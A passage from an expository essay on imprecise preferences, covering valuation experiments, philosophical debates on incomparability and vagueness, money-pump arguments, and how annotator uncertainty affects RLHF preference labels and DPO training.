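Giving a range may be an easy way to avoid thinking about a difficult question. In the Scottish survey, people who took less interest in the interview reported wider ranges, as we would expect if some of the width were due to lack of effort. But uninterested people may also have thought less about the beach before the survey, in which case their doubt would be real.

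Svedsater examined whether time to think affected how uncertain students at the London School of Economics were about what they would pay. The students stated how certain they were that they would give each of 11 amounts, from £2 to £400 a year, to a campaign to save the African elephant. Some answered on the spot, while others had 7 to 10 days to think about it and discuss it with friends. Those with more time were less uncertain, mainly because they gave lower figures for the amounts they were unlikely to pay. Another group first answered several questions about their reasons for supporting or opposing the campaign, but this had no effect.

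If quick answers exaggerate the upper limit in this way, a project that costs more than the average upper limit would still fail after people had thought about it. But some of the projects that a quick survey leaves undecided would change from undecided to failing.

Banerjee and Shogren ran a stricter test with students at the University of Wyoming, who bid for an imaginary good in an auction. They told each student the price at which they would buy the good back if that student won, so its true value to each student was known exactly. One group of 20 students had values between $0.40 and $8.40 and could bid either a single sum or a range. In theory they could do no better than bid the exact value, but 56% of their bids were ranges. On average, the lower end of a bid was 48 cents below the true value and the upper end was $1.64 above it.

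Another 20 students received a range of values, and a random draw from that range determined what the good was worth. These true ranges were 83 cents wide on average. The students' bids were about $1.97 wide, compared with about $2.12 in the group with exact values, so the width of a bid hardly indicated whether the student had an exact value or a range. In 37% of cases, the bid did not overlap with the true range.

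Banerjee and Shogren interpret their results more favourably, because the midpoints of the bids followed the true values fairly closely. Midpoints in one of the exact-value groups were 19% too high, but the overall result is reassuring for researchers who want an average. It is less useful to those who want to measure imprecision or use the limits as bounds. Unlike a survey, the auction gave students a reason to stretch the upper end, since a higher bid seemed to improve their chance of winning and the winner paid only the second-highest bid. In a later auction experiment, *Bidding Behaviour in Second-Price and Random Nth-Price Auctions with Interval Private Values* (Banerjee, Chakrabarti and Datta, 2023), most people again bid ranges, but those who disliked risk tended to prefer single sums. Whether someone reports a range may therefore depend on their attitude to risk as well as on how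 unsure they are.

### Does the format move the limits?

Offering people a way to express doubt may also encourage them to express it. Håkansson cited results from Vossler and McKee (2006) that suggest this happens with several existing formats. She thought her own question might be less prone to the problem because people consider their value and their certainty together. But she said this needed testing.

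The listed amounts could also influence the limits, as they could in a response table. *Bid Design Effects in Multiple Bounded Discrete Choice Contingent Valuation* (Poe, Welsh and colleagues, 2004) examines whether an amount's position in the list affects the answer. A researcher can measure how much the limits depend on the list by giving randomly chosen groups different lists for the same improvement. If a list that ends at £400 produces much higher upper limits than one that ends at £50, the amounts people are sure they would refuse depend more on the question than a core preference should.

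Yes/no questions have this difficulty too. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that the random assignment of prices to questionnaires can affect the estimated value. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* finds that when a survey asks about a second price after the first, the two answers imply closely related but different values. Recording how unsure people are may help reconcile results from different question formats. Hanley and Kriström cite a study by Ready, Navrud and Dubourg in which yes/no questions and payment cards gave different average values, but the difference shrank once the researchers allowed for how sure people were.

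Still, bounds on the average are only as reliable as the limits respondents give. Suppose the third invented respondent had seen a longer list and put their upper limit at £80 instead of £50. The highest possible average would rise from £33.33 to £43.33, and the result for the project costing £35 a head would change from a clear fail to undecided.

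## Is there a true value inside the range?

Marta says she isn't sure whether her gamble is worth more than £24. The gamble may have an exact value to her that she has failed to find, her answer may depend on the day, or there may be no exact value. Her range of £20 to £28 would look the same in all three cases. Pressing her for a single figure can make her answer more accurate only if an exact value exists.

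### An exact value she can't see

On the ignorance reading, the gamble has an exact value to Marta, say £24.37, but she has only noisy access to it. This reading assumes only a complete ranking and ordinary error. It explains why she hesitates near £24 but not near £10, and why raising the offer by £1 doesn't end her hesitation. She can place the gamble's value only to within about £4, so she won't notice when an extra £1 takes the offer above it. Isoni and colleagues' participants lowered their asking prices for a poor gamble as soon as they left a market with high prices, as if they had some sense of a value they had drifted from.

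It is harder to say what makes £24.37 correct and £24.60 wrong. A thermometer can misread a temperature because the temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer, but a gamble's value to Marta presumably depends on her attitudes. Someone defending the idea of a true value might define it as the figure she would reach after unlimited careful thought, but that works only if she would reach the same figure whether she started with the prize or the odds. They could also compare the value to the boundary of a word like "red", which some philosophers believe is sharp but impossible to locate. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, doesn't believe that redness can have a boundary nobody can detect.

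### A value that changes with the occasion

On the variability reading, Marta has an exact preference each time she chooses, but that preference varies. She says she is unsure because she realises she might choose differently another time. Cubitt and colleagues suggested this interpretation, and they found a weak link between wide ranges and variable valuations, which supports the interpretation. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Cailloux and Destercke quote, observed in 1969 that people often choose one option on some occasions and the other on others, even when nothing suggests their tastes have changed. He attributed this to momentary fluctuations in how they evaluate the options.

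Random fluctuation does not easily explain answers that shift in a predictable direction. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment with two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programmes, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers implying that they preferred the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options. A defender of variability could reply that each procedure draws on a different set of momentary preferences. But Marta's preference would then depend on the procedure as well as the day, which is close to the constructed-value view.

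### The small-improvement argument

On the indeterminacy reading, Marta has no exact value to find, on this occasion or any other. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated the idea with a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form of this small-improvement argument:

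1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things must also be better than the other. Raz infers that the careers are incomparable. He doesn't think this makes the choice unreasonable, since a person has good reasons for either career and can simply decide.

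Experimenters have turned the argument into a test of indifference, but Marta could pass that test without being in the situation Raz describes. The second premise is hard to deny. The first and third, however, state that one option is *not* better than another, and Marta can report only that she isn't sure. Let A be £24, A+ be £25 and B be her gamble. If the gamble is really worth £24.37 to her, it is better than £24 and worse than £25, so both premises are false, even though she would still hesitate.

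Nicolas Espinoza raises a different objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008). The words "better", "worse" and "equally good" may be vague, so it may be neither true nor false that the gamble is better than £24. The argument can't distinguish this from incomparability. Even if both objections hold, the argument still shows that Marta isn't knowingly indifferent, but it can't show why.

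### A fourth way to compare

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they may still compare in another way, by being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, who worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang considers two things incomparable only if nothing positive can be said about how they compare, and she argues that something can be said here.

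Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable to him. She holds that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. Working back up the series one step at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo.

Arguments of this form can fail. Marta is sure that she prefers the gamble to £10, and it seems that one extra penny could never make a sure person unsure. But repeating that step 1,400 times would imply that she is sure she prefers the gamble to £24, which she is not. Small differences can evidently add up to a change that no single one seems able to cause, so Chang has to explain why comparability differs from sureness in this respect.

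Derek Parfit proposed a similar relation, imprecise equality, which he insisted is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts" and not a result of vague words or missing knowledge. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of reasonable preferences. One thing is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and they are on a par if we are rationally permitted to prefer either. This definition fits the imprecision range fairly well. Marta's core preference would consist of the comparisons in which her values require one answer, and her range would consist of those in which her values permit either answer.

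### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome rejects both incomparability and parity because he thinks that the supposed examples involve only vagueness. He starts with a series of options that improve by tiny steps, and compares each with a fixed option outside the series. A list of rising sums of money compared with Marta's gamble is a series of this kind. At the bottom the gamble is better, at the top the money is better, and the dispute is about what happens between them. The argument runs as follows:

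1. Suppose there is a middle zone in which it is false that the money is better and also false that the gamble is better.
2. The edges of this zone are vague. For some sum near the top edge, say £27.80, it is neither true nor false that the money is better.
3. It is false that the gamble is better than £27.80, because the gamble isn't better than any sum in the zone or above it.
4. If it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
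5. Therefore, £27.80 is better than the gamble, which contradicts step 2.

The middle zone would need perfectly sharp edges to avoid the contradiction. Broome finds such edges implausible and concludes that the zone doesn't exist. He argues that throughout the disputed range, "the money is better" and "the gamble is better" are each neither true nor false.

To defend the collapsing principle, Broome imagines having to name a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. Wye is definitely not the greater, but it is unsettled whether Exe is. The suburb should obviously be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this could be obvious only if Exe were the greater.

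Erik Carlson offered a counterexample in which Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it seems indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Broome replied that Carlson had assumed that this sort of indeterminacy is possible, which was the point in dispute.

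That reply doesn't work against a later example in Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, which compares sets of men by how many tall men they contain. Set A contains ten tall men, set B contains ten tall men and one borderline tall man, and set C contains eleven tall men. It is false that A has more tall men than B, but not false that B has more than A. By the collapsing principle, B has more, so the borderline man must be tall. By the same reasoning, C has more than B, so he must not be tall. Applying the principle to a single borderline case therefore produces a contradiction.

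In his 2022 chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts a version of this counterexample and concedes that the principle isn't always true. He thinks it may still hold in ordinary cases, because Elson's comparisons have a contrived structure. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker principle, on which *x* must be either better than *y* or equally good. This avoids the contradiction and still rules out the middle zone, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz also doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability, and builds a formal model that contains both.

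The collapsing argument is therefore much weaker than it first appeared, but the vagueness reading doesn't depend on it. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends that reading without the collapsing principle. He argues that since nobody doubts that words like "better" are vague, anyone who wants a further kind of indeterminacy has to show why vagueness isn't enough.

Broome now relies more on an argument from gradation. As the sum rises from £20 to £28, it seems to come steadily closer to being better than the gamble. If the claim that the money is better were false throughout a middle zone, the money would not come closer to being better within that zone. Butler and Loomes's participants did move by degrees, from "definitely" to "probably" and back to "definitely". But they would also have done so if they were becoming more confident about an exact value, or more likely to choose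 the money on a given day. Someone who believes in incomparability could add that the progress is in Marta's confidence, not in the values she is comparing.

On the vagueness reading, it can be true that some sum is exactly as good as the gamble without this being true of any particular sum. On a standard theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its vague words exact. Suppose each acceptable way of making "better for Marta" exact selects one sum between £20 and £28 that equals the gamble, and different ways select different sums. Then it is true under every one of them that some sum equals the gamble, but no particular sum is selected by them all.

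### Utility without a complete ranking

Economists can study missing preferences without deciding why they are missing. In standard expected utility theory, a person prefers A to B if and only if A has the higher utility. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 what remains if the theory no longer requires a preference or indifference between every two options but keeps its other main assumptions. There is still a utility function *u* such that

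if A is preferred to B, then u(A) > u(B),

but the reverse no longer follows. A higher utility doesn't imply a preference.

Suppose the utility of each sum of money is its amount in pounds and the utility of Marta's gamble is 24. These numbers fit every preference she is sure of, since the gamble scores above every sum below £20 and below every sum above £28. They also rank the gamble above £22, although she has no preference between those two. Any utility from 20 to 28 for the gamble would fit her sure preferences equally well, and a certainty equivalent is one of these numbers. A researcher who records only this number will predict her core preference correctly, but will also attribute preferences to her that she doesn't have.

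To avoid this, the researcher can keep the whole set of numbers and count a preference only when it holds for all of them. Truman Bewley applied this idea to beliefs about the odds in a model from the 1980s. In his model, a person prefers one option to another only if it is better at every chance she considers possible. He also assumes inertia, meaning that she keeps what she has unless she prefers the alternative. Suppose a ticket pays £50 if a certain team wins, and Marta thinks the team's chance is somewhere from 40% to 56%. If she cares only about average payouts, the ticket is worth £20 to £28 to her. She will therefore pay at most £20 for it, and once she owns it she will ask for at least £28.

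This matches the cautious prices that Bayrak and Kriström found for lottery tickets, although people also report doubt when they know the odds.

Keeping the whole set of numbers also solves a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare posed about options on a par. In a version for Marta, she chooses between two packages, and a coin flip decides what she gets from the one she picks.

| | Heads | Tails |
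|---|---|---|
| First package | Gamble plus £1 | £25 |
| Second package | £24 | Gamble |

Whichever way the coin lands, she isn't sure that the first package gives her the better result. Yet it seems foolish not to take it, since it offers the same two things as the second package with an extra pound added to each. Hare agrees that she should take the extra money. If the gamble is worth v pounds, the average value of the first package is ½(v + 1 + 25), and that of the second is ½(24 + v). The first is worth £1 more whatever v is, so she definitely prefers it, despite being unsure about every possible outcome.

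### Levi's unresolved conflicts

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people's values, as well as their beliefs, can be indeterminate. Someone may have several standards for judging options and be unable to settle which should prevail. In Levi's theory, such a person may choose any option that is best by at least one of the standards they have not ruled out. If several options qualify, the person may use a secondary rule to choose between them.

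A person like this can easily make a standard reversal. Suppose Marta is considering Butler and Loomes's bets, a 25% chance of A$80 and a 70% chance of A$24, and is torn between judging them by their average payout and judging them more cautiously.

| Standard | $-bet | P-bet |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | A$20.00 | A$16.80 |
| Cautious | A$5.00 | A$11.76 |

In a direct choice, her two standards rank the bets differently, so she uses a secondary rule and takes the P-bet, which is more likely to pay something. When she names a selling price, she asks for enough to satisfy both standards, which is A$20 for the $-bet and A$16.80 for the P-bet. She has chosen the P-bet and priced the $-bet higher without making any error.

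Levi also proposed a specific explanation of how people behaved in the experiments. In *Levi's account of preference reversals* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2003), Angner agrees that someone who follows Levi's theory may exhibit reversals, but argues that the available evidence appears to count against Levi's specific explanation.

The simple version above also predicts that standard reversals should disappear when people state buying prices. If Marta were buying, the highest prices that satisfy both standards would be A$5 for the $-bet and A$11.76 for the P-bet, which agree with her choice. Yet in the first round of Loomes and colleagues' auctions, standard reversals outnumbered counter-reversals by 39 to 10. This doesn't refute the idea that people have unresolved conflicts, because a theorist can replace the secondary rule or add another standard, but the theory predicts very little about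 reversals until someone specifies the standards and the secondary rule.

### What each reading predicts

| | Ignorance | Variability | Indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further information | The range narrows towards the exact value | Choices still vary from one occasion to another | The range may narrow, but some of it remains |
| Convergence from different starting points | Answers meet at one value | Averages of many answers meet, but single answers keep varying | Answers may settle at different values |
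| Regret about a trade inside the range | Reasonable if the person learns that they misjudged the value | Comes and goes with the preference | There was no misjudgment to regret |
| Paying for advice | Worthwhile if the adviser can help find the value | Little use, since choosing already reveals the current preference | Worthwhile for missing facts, but not for an exact value |

All three readings allow that someone who knows little about a good will become surer of its value after learning more, so their predictions differ less than they seem to. Gambles are useful here because the experimenter states every prize and its probability, so the people who still report a range, as most do, can be ignorant only of their own tastes. But nobody can prove that Marta has learned everything about her tastes, so a range that remains after much thought may mean that her preferences are indeterminate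 or only that she has more to learn about them.

Convergence is more informative. The ignorance reading would have strong support if people who started from very different prices each settled on a single value of their own and returned to it in new settings. In the market experiments, prices moved closer together but didn't fully converge. That fits indeterminacy, though learning may have been incomplete. Averages don't separate ignorance from variability. If Marta's answers scatter around £24, their average will approach £24 whether she is misreading a fixed value or has a slightly different preference each day. Asking for £27 one day would be a mistake on the ignorance reading but not on the variability reading, and her answers don't show which reading is correct.

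Regret is poor evidence for any of the readings. James Griffin points out that a person can feel a loss whenever what they gave up differs in kind from what they received. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may still miss the chocolate ice cream they turned down. A feeling of loss after a hard choice therefore doesn't show that the options were incomparable, or that the person chose wrongly.

Willingness to pay for advice gives a more precise prediction. Suppose Marta has to choose between the gamble and £24, and believes that the gamble's exact value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from £20 to £28. Without advice, she expects £24 from either option. An adviser who knew the exact value would tell her to take the gamble whenever it was worth more than £24, which would happen half the time and gain her £2 on average. The advice is therefore worth

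½ × £2 = £1.

The advice would be worth less if the sure sum were nearer either end of her range, and worthless at £20 or £28. If there is no exact value, no adviser can know it. But what Marta would pay depends on what she believes about her preferences. She might pay for help in finding a value that doesn't exist, or refuse to pay because she wrongly thinks there is nothing to find. She might also pay to have someone else make the decision. An experiment on advice would therefore be better evidence of how people understand their own doubt than of which reading is correct.

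### Can someone with incomplete preferences be led into a sure loss?

Marta lost £5 earlier by buying her gamble at £27 and selling it at £22. She wasn't sure that either trade was bad, and a trader could repeat both with her. Critics of incomplete preferences take this as a sign of irrationality.

Broome makes the same point with a story from Jean-Paul Sartre about a student in wartime France who had to choose between looking after his mother and trying to join the Free French Forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe route and stays at home. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Neither choice seems wrong if the options are incomparable, but he ends up with a clearly worse journey than the one he turned down.

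Both losses require a rule that ignores the past and lets a person take any option unless they are sure that another currently available option is better. Bewley's inertia would have prevented Marta's loss, because she would never have paid more than £20 or accepted less than £28. But she would also have forgone many trades that might have suited her. Inertia also gives no guidance when she has to choose between two new options and can't keep what she has.

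A less restrictive rule would take Marta's past choices into account. She could refuse any option that she is sure is worse than something she gave up earlier. If she had paid £27 for the gamble, she wouldn't then sell it for £22. But the rule should apply only when she is unsure which of her current options is better. If she had foolishly paid £35 for the gamble, she should still accept £30 for it, because she is sure that £30 is better than the gamble. Broome uses an example of this form to argue that an earlier mistake can change what a person ought to do next.

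Even with that limit, it has the odd result that two people with identical preferences, who own the same gamble and receive the same offer, may have to respond differently because they paid different prices. Philosophers have tried to explain why the past should matter. Broome once argued from the fact that intentions tend to persist, but the student can always reconsider. Chang suggests that by committing himself to his mother, the student gives himself a new reason to stay. That would protect him, but Chang accepts that people may drift into a choice without committing themselves.

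The vagueness reading explains what went wrong without appealing to intentions or commitments. No exact value for Marta's gamble could be both at least £27 and at most £22, so at least one of her trades was a mistake, even if there is no fact about which one. The same explanation works on the ignorance reading, where there is such a fact but she doesn't know it.

She can also avoid the loss by planning ahead. If she knows that both offers are coming, she can compare whole sequences of trades and see that buying at £27 and selling at £22 is worse than doing nothing. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), Rabinowicz argues that traders can exploit a competent person this way only if that person decides each issue separately. Planning everything together can be burdensome, so he thinks such arguments give people a practical reason to have orderly preferences but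 don't prove that disorderly ones are irrational. Levi went further and held that arguments from losses spread over time have no force, though he accepted arguments from a sure loss on trades made at a single time.

A loss of this kind also does not show that a person's preferences are incomplete. Someone whose preference is exact but changes overnight might value the gamble at £27 on Monday and £22 on Tuesday, and would lose the same £5.

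## Which preference labels carry information?

Developers of AI systems also depend on people's stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator typically reads a prompt and two answers from a language model and picks the better one. The record of that pick is a preference label. Developers use many such labels to fit a reward model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

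*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a dataset of more than 40,000 labelled pairs of responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject a pair as invalid, but they couldn't call the responses equal or say they were unsure.

Language models also label data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces instructions for a model judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that developers expect both to influence its choices.

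Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that preference labels are not ground truth, because people judge under particular instructions, often with little time and some ambiguity. The imprecision view is more specific about which labels to trust. On this view, a label reflects the annotator's preference when they are sure which answer is better, but partly reflects the elicitation procedure when they are unsure.

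### One hundred pairs

Suppose Marta labels 100 pairs of answers, and A is the longer answer in each. The answers have no price, so a pair counts as inside her imprecision range if she isn't sure which answer she prefers. Sixty pairs are outside the range, and she labels each of them the same way every time. For the forty pairs inside it, her labels depend on the procedure. Under procedure X, she sees both answers side by side and picks A 80% of the time. Under procedure Y, she rates each answer separately and gives A the higher rating 20% of the time.

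If she labels an unsure pair twice under X, the labels agree when she picks A both times or B both times, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If she labels it once under each procedure, the probability of agreement is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Over all 100 pairs, the expected rates of agreement are

within X: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.68 = 87.2%

between X and Y: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.32 = 72.8%.

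A developer who used only X might conclude that Marta has a stable preference in about 87 of the pairs, when the true number is 60. A reward model would learn from the other 40 pairs that she likes long answers if the developer used X, and the opposite if the developer used Y.

Asking more often under X makes this harder to notice, because repetition averages out Marta's randomness but not the effect of the procedure. If she labels each pair five times and the developer records the majority answer, A wins about 94% of the unsure pairs. Two sets of majority labels from X would agree on 95.6% of all pairs, but a set from X and a set from Y would agree on only 64.4%.

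Agreement between annotators can mislead in the same way. Two people with Marta's sure preferences and her habits under X would also agree 87.2% of the time. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two psychotherapists agreed on 87% of the pairs they judged. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how often either was sure, or whether they would have agreed as often under another procedure.

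### The case for keeping close pairs

There is a strong argument against discarding Marta's forty unsure pairs. If people pick the better answer more reliably the more they prefer it, how often they pick it shows how much better it is. In the choice model behind most reward models, for example, an answer that is better by 1 unit wins about 73% of the time, one better by 5 units wins 99.3%, and one better by 6 units wins 99.8%.

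With 100 labels for each pair, a researcher can easily tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, because one answer wins about 73 times instead of 50. Gaps of 5 and 6 look the same, because the better answer wins almost every time in both cases. Pairs that people always label the same way therefore show which answer is better but hardly anything about how much better. A developer needs to know the size of the gap when a change improves one thing and worsens another, such as making an answer clearer but less complete.

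Dropping inconsistent labels also biases the estimate. Suppose a developer labels the 73% pair twice and keeps the labels only if they agree. The better answer wins both times with probability 0.73² = 0.53, and the worse one with probability 0.27² = 0.07. Among the remaining labels, the better answer wins 0.53 ÷ 0.60 = 88% of the time. In the same choice model, that is a gap of 2, so the filter doubles the apparent strength of the preference.

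*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) gives this argument some support. The more confident human annotators were in a label, the further apart a reward model tended to score the two answers. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, warns that labels become noisy and costly when the answers are too similar. A researcher needs about 800 labels to show reliably that people pick an answer 55% of the time rather than 50%.

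The argument holds only if the percentages reflect the preference and would be much the same under another procedure. If Marta picked A 73% of the time under both X and Y, we could reasonably say that she slightly prefers A. But her shares under X and Y point in opposite directions, so neither shows how much she prefers A. Dropping close pairs wouldn't solve this, because an 80% share is not close to even, and a developer who dropped only near-even pairs under X would keep all forty.

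### When do two procedures really disagree?

Two procedures can give different percentages even if preferences are perfectly stable. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the difference can be. In their model, people have fixed values, but their choices between gambles may be more or less noisy than their valuations of them.

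If the noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, someone who prefers A will favour A at least half the time under either procedure. They might favour it 90% of the time under one and 60% under a noisier one. Marta's 80% and 20% are on opposite sides of 50%, so noise of this kind around a single preference can't explain them.

Researchers usually have one answer from each of many people, so they need a test for groups. Each person's two percentages are on the same side of 50%, so they differ by at most 50 points, and so do the group's two averages. Those averages must also be on the same side of 50% if noise is unrelated to people's preferences and those preferences are spread symmetrically around their average.

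O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to two sets of experiments on gambles.

| | 323 earlier experiments | 424 experiments from two recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| More people preferred the safer option when choosing than when valuing | 72% | 80% |
| Choice and valuation shares differed significantly (two-sided test) | 67% | 55% |
| Shares were on opposite sides of one half | 45% | 23% |
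| Shares were significantly on opposite sides of one half | 20% | 12% |

Under the usual standard, most of these experiments show that preferences depend on the procedure, but under the new one, 80% to 90% are consistent with stable preferences. The new test is easy to pass, however, because half of all possible combinations of the two shares pass it. Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, described earlier, would fail even the 50-point test, because about 78% of their participants chose the P-bet more often than the $-bet, but at most 18% valued it more highly.

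In the two recent papers, the same people made choices and stated values, which allows a stricter test. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted these experiments into 84 groups. Assuming that preferences and noise follow bell curves, they rejected the hypothesis that choices and valuations reflect the same average preferences in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method. Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the rest. When a gamble had two outcomes, people tended to be more cautious in choosing between it and a sure sum than in stating its value, but the pattern reversed when the gamble had three. If procedures affect preference labels just as unevenly, a developer couldn't remove the effect with one general correction.

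These rejections could also mean that the assumptions are wrong. The median valuation was $2.77 above the average, so the answers were not symmetric. The analysis included no measure of how sure people were, so it can't show whether the instability was confined to their imprecision ranges.

Choices varied about twice as much as valuations, which suggests that valuations are more precise if preferences are stable. O'Donoghue and colleagues still advise researchers to collect both from the same people, to detect and perhaps correct inconsistencies. They also say their reasoning applies to any two options. For preference labels, the equivalent would be for annotators to compare some pairs directly and rate the same answers separately.

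### Do annotators repeat their labels?

Few datasets contain repeated labels from the same person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. People could call one answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier judgments.

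People preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first said "much better" (34 of 46), and in 58.6% where they had said "slightly better" (17 of 29). We would expect a difference in this direction if weak preferences are less certain, but with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance. People also failed to repeat more than a quarter of their strong preferences, which fits poorly with the imprecision view, although nobody asked them how sure they were.

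The researchers then used only the 291 pairs labeled "much better". Their reward model predicted people's preferences in 72.8% of these, almost as often as people had repeated such preferences themselves. They did not compare it with a model trained on all the pairs, so the result doesn't show whether dropping the weaker labels helped.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets. In one, people had rated AI answers from 0 to 100. When the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the other, people had rated how harmful prompts were. Ratings of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

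People whose ratings vary this much may still make the same choices. Someone who rates an answer 90 on one day and 65 on another may always prefer it to an answer they would rate 30. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges to people having no real preference. But they inferred this from the content of the exchanges, and a person can be certain that a greeting is fine without knowing what number to give it.

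Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that inconsistency is more than random noise. Part of the difference may simply arise because someone who rates almost everything 100 is bound to be consistent. Either way, removing annotators changes whose opinions count. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether such filtering improves reward models is still an open question.

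### One person's doubt and other people's opinions

With only one label from each annotator, a developer can't tell whether the annotators disagree or are unsure. The labels split about evenly if half of the annotators are sure that A is better and the other half are sure that B is better, but also if everyone is unsure and guesses. The difference matters because a developer whose annotators disagree has to decide whose preferences to follow or train different models for different people, whereas unsure annotators give the developer little preference to follow.

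For each pair of answers in their dataset, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most. They discarded the pair if even those three differed widely, and otherwise averaged them. They left a pair out of reward-model training if the average rounded to zero, which under these rules happened only when some annotators said one answer was slightly better and others said the other was. The labels don't show whether these annotators were unsure or each had a slight preference that they would repeat every time.

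Wang and colleagues report agreement among annotators of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They calculated this after removing outlying judgements and contested pairs, so it overstates how often annotators originally agreed.

Grades may also mean different things to different groups. Annotators from one company mostly gave firm judgements, while those from another, who handled the prompts in other languages, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and produced more similar answers. Training can affect labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people one of two standards for judging moves in a simple grid game, and the people's labels then followed that standard more closely. But the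 training may have changed the question they were answering, so the result doesn't show that only their unsure answers changed.

### What happens when developers drop close pairs?

Most research on this question uses the margin between two answers, which is the difference between their scores. The scores usually come from a language model or a reward model, so a small margin shows that a program rated the answers similarly, but not that any person was unsure.

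Many of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the labels, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, drew 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of margin and trained a model on each set with DPO. Models trained on pairs with smaller margins performed worse. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for image generators, which improved faster and ended up better when trained on the pairs with the largest margins.

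Close pairs can still be useful. Pang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on most of the data, then had it imitate the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it scored lower than DPO on all the pairs, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%. When Pang and colleagues used imitation for about half of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 3.8%.

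Imitation uses only the preferred answer in each pair, so the close pairs may have helped because they contained good answers to copy, even if their labels carried little information. Having the model imitate a randomly chosen answer from each close pair would test this.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tried to use the strength of preferences without relying on grades. In their method, an annotator compares two preferences and says which is stronger, but they simulated these comparisons from existing scores in their main experiment. One version of the method gave weak and strong preferences equal representation and predicted new labels about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best existing alternative. However, it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones, and they found that this trade-off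 can make the model's own answers worse. Accuracy over all labels therefore doesn't reliably show whether close pairs help.

The effect of the margin is also hard to separate from the effect of having less data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum margin from one to five, which reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, and did not train a model on unfiltered data for comparison. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained 84 models on different selections of pairs. Small margins gave poor results, but no selection made a model worse than it was before training.

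There is good evidence that DPO learns less from close pairs, at least when a model supplies the scores, and this is a practical reason to give such pairs less weight in DPO. But this evidence doesn't show whether labels from unsure people contain information, because none of these researchers measured annotators' doubt and then trained models with and without the doubtful labels.

### What would it cost to find out?

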